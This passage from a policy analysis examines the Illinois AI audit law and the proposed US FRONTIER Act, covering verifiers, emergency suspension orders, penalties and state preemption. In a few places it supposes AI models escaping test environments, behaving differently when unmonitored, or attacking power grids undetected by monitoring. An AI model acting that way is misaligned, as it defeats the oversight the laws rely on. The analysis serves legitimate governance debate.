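| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Nobody at the factory | People who repeated some measurements |
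| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The developer | Nobody with that specific job |

The ban on paying for a particular result prevents the most blatant abuse, but a developer can still switch to a more lenient auditor the following year, which gives an auditor who hopes to be rehired a reason to be lenient. The Act also does not expressly prevent the auditor from selling the developer other services, as Andersen did.

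The audit is also fairly narrow. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own safety framework. A developer with a weak framework could follow it faithfully and pass. The duty to have a framework begins on the same day as the audits, so the first auditors will have only a short record to examine.

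Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details, so officials may not see the passages that explain a failure. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate first passed set a penalty of up to $1 million for skipping an audit and up to $3 million for a later violation. A developer that expected a damaging report might prefer paying the penalty to being audited.

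Illinois legislators have until 2028 to strengthen the system. They could have the state assign auditors from an approved list and pay them from the fees it already collects from developers. Auditors should serve fixed terms of several years so that a developer cannot drop one after a bad report. They should also send their unredacted reports directly to the state. Illinois would also need a few technical staff to repeat part of each audit, or to license and inspect the auditors, as the FRONTIER Act would have federal officials do for its verification organizations.

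## Testing one bill against these steps: the US FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would put licensed private verifiers into federal law and let a cabinet secretary switch off an AI model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August, cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to debate and amend the bill in September and to add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

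As introduced in the U.S. House, the FRONTIER Act sorts frontier developers into three tiers. All of them must report new models and serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years count as "large" and must also register, publish a safety framework and hire auditors. Only "very large" developers need a licensed verifier. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that about five companies are in the top tier.

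### Discretion

The FRONTIER Act specifies how much harm counts as a catastrophe but is much vaguer about how much risk of one is tolerable. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk", and verifiers would judge the largest developers by that test.

Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the developer had refused to spend $10 million on a precaution that would have halved the risk, preventing $5 billion in expected damage. A better test would also require any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The definition also doesn't specify how to weigh deaths against revenue.

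The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would fill in the technical details through three sets of rules, all due within 180 days. This division of work is sensible, except that the Under Secretary could not lower the coverage thresholds. But the rules may not be enforceable. According to the summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, safety frameworks must conform to the Under Secretary's minimum requirements. But Section 4 of the bill requires a framework to satisfy only the statute's own list, and it penalizes a developer that "violates this section". A developer could therefore argue that there is no penalty for ignoring the rules. A judge might reject that argument, since minimum requirements that bind nobody would be pointless, but the sponsors could settle the matter by adding a short clause to the bill.

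### Location and appointment

The bill creates its regulator, the Under Secretary, only through a definition, which describes an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. It suggests that the difference is an accident of naming, because the June draft gave most of the Under Secretary's duties to the director of the federal testing centre, CAISI, whom the Secretary would also have appointed.

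This method of appointment is probably lawful, since the Constitution lets Congress allow department heads to appoint subordinate officers. It is still a poor choice, because senators would have no confirmation hearing where they could ask a candidate about ties to a developer, and the bill sets no qualifications or fixed term. After *Slaughter*, Congress could not have protected the Under Secretary from dismissal by the president, but the sponsors left out milder safeguards that are still available.

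The Secretary, whose department also promotes American business, keeps the power to issue emergency orders. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing one but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

### Accountability

The Secretary would have to send Congress each emergency order within three days, along with the reasons, and report twice a year on the use of the power. The public would see final orders but not provisional ones.

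Congress would find the regulator's ordinary work much harder to follow. From January 2028 it would receive a yearly report on incidents containing only "anonymized and aggregated" information, the same weakness as in New York. The Under Secretary would have to read every incident report from a developer, but would not have to act on it or explain why not. A more useful check comes from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, which would report each year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are from the industry. Congress could question the regulator's boldest decisions, but it would rarely find out when the regulator had not opened an investigation.

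### Legal durability

Its ability to withstand court challenges is one of the bill's better features. The bill expressly grants the power to suspend a model, which should satisfy judges who apply the major questions doctrine. Its definition of a catastrophe limits the Secretary's authority in a way courts can check. The Under Secretary has to take public comments before issuing rules, and the government has to sue to collect a penalty, so a developer can have a jury trial.

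The disclosure duty is more vulnerable. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish the results of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A company could call that compelled opinion, as the companies in the California cases did, and a court might strike the duty down. Parshall points out that the bill has no severability clause and does not tie its limits on state law to the federal duties. Courts usually strike out only the invalid part of a statute, so states could still be barred from requiring disclosure after a court struck down the federal requirement. The sponsors could prevent this by adding a clause that revives state law whenever a court blocks the matching federal duty.

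### Information

Parshall complains that the bill provides for incident reports but not for anyone to investigate them. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the report need only include the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, plus anything the Under Secretary later adds by rule. The Under Secretary has no general power to demand documents, interview staff or test a model.

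The categories of reportable incident are broad. "Loss of control" of a frontier model is reportable even if nobody is hurt, and Parshall reads the phrase as covering any escape from a test environment. Under that reading, developers would have a reason to build models that don't try to escape. But they could also accidentally train models to try only when they aren't monitored, which would reduce the number of reports and make the danger worse.

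Officials have more access to the top tier than Parshall's description suggests. They can order a new assessment of a very large developer at any time, and can ask for the verifier's unredacted report and supporting materials. But the penalty clause doesn't cover the subsection on unredacted materials, so a developer that refused to provide them would owe no fine for the delay, though the attorney general could still seek an injunction. For developers below the top tier, officials see the annual audit report only after the company has redacted it.

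The bill does only moderately well on the earlier test of a dangerous model that a company uses internally before release. It doesn't require anyone to tell the government when training starts. A large developer's quarterly summary of internal risks might arrive in time, but a verifier with access to "records, personnel, systems" has a better chance of noticing such a model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment praised that insight into internal use in *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from the Office of Lori Trahan.

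Parshall would add an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines air crashes and can issue subpoenas. The government has already tried a weaker version for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created in 2022 under an executive order and had no subpoena power. The board traced the causes of a breach at Microsoft, but the administration dissolved it by memo in January 2025 while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attack on telecommunications companies. Officials could not have done this if a statute had established the board, though a statute would not have guaranteed it good leaders or enough money.

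### Orders in ordinary cases

A verifier that finds a weakness can recommend a correction. The developer then has 14 days to describe the action it has taken or "intends to take", and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. No clause clearly obliges the developer to make the correction, and the Under Secretary cannot order it to.

The attorney general can ask a court to make a developer comply with the bill, which includes following its own safety framework. That helps if the developer ignores a good framework, but not if it follows a bad one. In that case, the government would have no formal step between a recommendation and an emergency order, so it might have to wait until a fault had become an imminent catastrophic risk.

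### Emergency orders

Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and main reasons.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this covers a small but real chance that exists today, even if the disaster would be years away. A developer would argue that the ordinary meaning of "imminent" requires more than that, and a judge would have to decide.

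The bill is also unclear about how to treat a model when rival models are just as dangerous. A model counts as a weapons risk only if its assistance "is not publicly available", and a developer would cite that phrase if competitors' models already offered the same help. The government would reply that the bill excludes publicly accessible information only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that eight other models could produce the same exploit, would have raised this dispute.

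The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who published no methods would not have to prepare one, so the bill should require the Secretary to publish methods.

**Provisional orders.** The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination", before making the full finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the fault, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts.

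The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase. Federal contracting rules define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard, but a fair one for an emergency. The Secretary can pick the hearing officer.

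**Final orders.** A final order requires the written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, with no limit on renewals, but must make a new finding each time. The order must state what would end it, so the developer knows what to fix. The Secretary must lift it once the risk has passed. Requiring a judge to approve every renewal after the first would make it harder to turn a temporary suspension into a permanent one.

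**Judicial review.** Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge to an order. The court must set a schedule within ten days, and the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can overturn a final order that is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge checks the Secretary's reasoning but does not decide the technical question afresh.

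Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would examine whether the evidence had justified it. A developer that earned half of its $50 billion annual revenue from the affected model would lose about $3 billion over the order's 45 days. A Secretary with a grudge could do that to a company once without having to defend the evidence to a judge. Review after two weeks would leave the government enough time to deal with a real emergency.

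Section 8 is "the exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can sue to stop an official from doing so any other way. Parshall suspects that Congress wants to take back some control from the executive. He also worries that the bill gives Commerce the lead without explaining how the department would work with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency during an attack.

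The clause looks like a response to June's export-control letter, but it might not have stopped that letter. It applies only if the official acts "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter gave no details of the concern and relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Officials could also describe a danger, such as an attack that might kill 30 people, as too small for Section 8 and use an older law with fewer safeguards. A broader clause would cover any federal order to suspend a model for safety reasons and let officials deal with smaller dangers under the same procedure.

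Section 8 handles two problems that the EU's Article 93 leaves open. An order can apply only to particular users or uses, or only while a named safeguard is missing. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by releasing a slightly different successor.

### A dangerous model inside the company

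Suppose a very large developer uses a new model only for its own research. Its verifier approved the company's safeguards earlier, but now finds that the model could attack power networks and that the company's monitoring would probably miss such an attack. Assume the Secretary acts on day 5 without advance notice, and the company waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
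|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| 3 | Deadline for the verifier to refer the matter to the Secretary |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order |
| 7 | Deadline for the verifier's supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the company |
| 8 | Deadline for the Secretary to send the order to Congress |
| 14 | The company must tell the verifier how it will fix the fault |
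| 15 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 21 | The verifier must give its opinion of the fix |
| 28 | The company must send its response and that opinion to the Under Secretary |
| 45 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision after the hearing |
| 49 | The Secretary issues a final order, one day before the provisional one would lapse |
| 50 | The company sues |
| 60 | The court must have set a schedule |
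| 139 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

The company could keep using the model until day 5, because the verifier has no power to stop it. The three-day period also starts only when the verifier reaches its determination, so a verifier that hoped to keep its client could keep investigating for weeks before reaching one.

The Secretary has no deadline for acting on the referral. If the Secretary ignored it, Congress would not automatically be told. State attorneys general who had signed up for verifiers' reports would be told, but they could not issue an emergency order themselves. A better bill would give the Secretary three days to act or to send Congress the reasons for not acting.

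This sequence depends on the company having a verifier. Smaller frontier developers don't need one. The Secretary can suspend their models too, but nobody has a duty to refer the danger. Section 8 would not apply if the model had taken less than 10^26 operations to train.

### Penalties

A developer that breaks its disclosure or verification duties owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. The state laws leave open how to count violations. For the developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, one continuing violation would cost up to $365 million a year. Even at the maximum, the penalty would take 500 days to cancel out a gain of $500 million, so it is far better than New York's but still too low to deter a breach that pays off quickly.

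Violating an emergency order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. If the suspended model earned half of the same developer's revenue, it would bring in about $68 million a day, and the company could pay the fine and keep most of the money. The other sanctions should deter executives who would treat the fine as a cost of business. A court must order compliance once the government proves a violation, and anyone who wilfully breaks an emergency order faces up to ten years in prison.

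The Under Secretary cannot sue, so the US attorney general brings the federal cases. State attorneys general who opt in can also sue for the ordinary penalties after giving notice, without waiting for federal officials to decline the case. But a federal lawsuit puts a state's case over the same violations on hold, with no time limit. The children's privacy law has the same loophole. States have no role in enforcing emergency orders. Even so, the bill gives ordinary violations more potential enforcers than most federal laws do, which is one of its strengths.

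### Capacity

The bill fails the funding and staffing step outright because it authorizes no money for the Under Secretary's office and gives it no special power to hire technical experts. The office can charge large developers fees, but only to cover the cost of the registry. With almost no staff, it would have to write three sets of rules in 180 days, read every incident report and license an industry that barely exists. Supervising five developers properly would take about 114 people and $60 million a year, according to the earlier estimate.

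Verifiers would do much of the oversight, so their incentives matter. The Under Secretary must license them and check their independence from the AI industry, which Illinois does not do for its auditors. But each developer chooses its own verifier, and the bill does not stop it from switching to another. All the verifiers would depend on about five possible clients.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the advocacy group Fathom, praised a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill partly fits that description. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. That exception could encourage verifiers to recommend every precaution they can think of to protect their licences. But victims of a disaster could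 sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, so a verifier that was merely careless would not owe them damages.

### What the states would lose

Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315. It is uncertain whether the clause would reach them, because California could argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new."

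The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin immediately while the private verification market "will take years to set up". The bill's deadlines support the objection. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late December. If the first licence took six more months, the largest developers would not need a verifier until the middle of 2029. The gap is shorter for incident reports, but the Under Secretary would still have 180 days to create the system for receiving them.

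ARI also fears that courts will apply the clause to ordinary harms to patients and consumers. The incident-reporting part justifies that fear, because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. If a model below the compute threshold escaped, the bill would not require a report, and a state could not impose a new reporting duty either. The sponsors could avoid this by barring state rules only for models and developers that the federal rules cover.

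### The June draft and the November revisions

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, the 269-page discussion draft that the same two sponsors released in June. They took seven weeks to turn its provisions on frontier developers into the FRONTIER Act.

| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, under a director the Secretary appoints | An Under Secretary the Secretary appoints |
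| Money authorized | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Pay for technical experts | Can exceed the general federal scale | No special authority |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None |
| State laws | A broad bar on regulating model development, for three years | A bar covering three subjects, permanently |

The draft would have authorized $100 million, $40 million more than the estimated cost of supervising five developers. But Congress would still have had to approve the actual funding each year.

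The loss of whistleblower protection is hard to explain, because the Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) had presented it as one of the draft's main requirements. Under the new bill, any "member of the public" can confidentially report a critical safety incident, so ARI goes too far in complaining that whistleblowers have no way to report a violation. But the bill would not protect an employee who made such a report from being fired. State whistleblower laws may survive, since Section 9 concerns disclosure by developers, not by their staff.

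Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative" because it preempted so much state law. After the sponsors narrowed the preemption, Bullock called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". But the revised bill's limits on state law never expire, so if the federal regulator turned out to be weak, states would need another act of Congress to get their powers back.

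On 19 November Trahan proposed revisions that would give the regulator a Senate-confirmed head, add corrective orders and preserve stronger state laws. Corrective orders are the most valuable of the three because they would let the regulator require a repair long before a fault became an emergency. Preserving stronger state laws would remove most of the danger in Section 9, but it would also give up the single national standard that many developers want. Senate confirmation would help less, since a president could still dismiss the head at any time. None of these changes would provide money or a power to demand documents. Corrective orders in particular need both, and an official who cannot inspect a model will struggle to specify how the developer should fix it.

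### Is a flawed bill worth passing?

Obernolte argues that the bill would protect the public and give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill's light touch and thinks verifiers can adapt to new technology faster than fixed rules can. Capitol Releases reported that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also supports it. Several other supporters asked for changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements are ready.

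ARI's deeper objection is that developers would still weigh a dangerous model's benefits against its risks themselves and decide whether to release it. Supporters can answer that the Secretary could suspend the model before or after release. But the Secretary would have to know about the danger in time, which is doubtful given the bill's weak powers to obtain information. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* proposes that government do the verification itself at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy private market develops. That is better than waiting for the first licence, but it would need staff that the bill does not fund.

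The bill would improve on having no federal law by adding a usable emergency power and much more information about the largest developers. Its gain over the state laws it would displace is less certain, because some state duties already apply and several of the federal ones would start years later. If Congress funded the office and delayed preemption until each federal duty took effect, the case for passing the bill would be strong even with its other faults.

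### Blocking releases, or banning the technology

Senate negotiators have a plan to let the government block the release of a model. This would answer ARI's objection, because the developer would no longer make the final decision. It would also require far more staff, since an understaffed office could delay safe models for months. As with new medicines, much would depend on whether a developer may release its model if officials miss their deadline.

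Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Because Congress itself would impose the ban, a lenient official could not permit such systems. Officials would still have to decide which models had the forbidden traits, and disputes over borderline cases could be fierce.

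A separate department would have no duty to promote the rest of American business, but its secretary would sit in the president's cabinet and be as easy to dismiss as the Secretary of Commerce. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

### The new Congress in January

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. H.R. 9925 and the Sanders–Casar bill would both lose their numbers and their places in committee. Congress could still pass the FRONTIER Act in the remaining weeks, most plausibly as part of a larger bill that has to pass. Otherwise, a member of the new House would have to reintroduce it and the committees would start over, though they could reuse the text and Trahan's revisions.

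A new version of the bill would again face opposition to preemption. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" when the June draft appeared, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress begins. By the time a committee takes up the new version, developers will be filing reports under those laws, and members will be able to compare the federal proposal with state systems already in operation.
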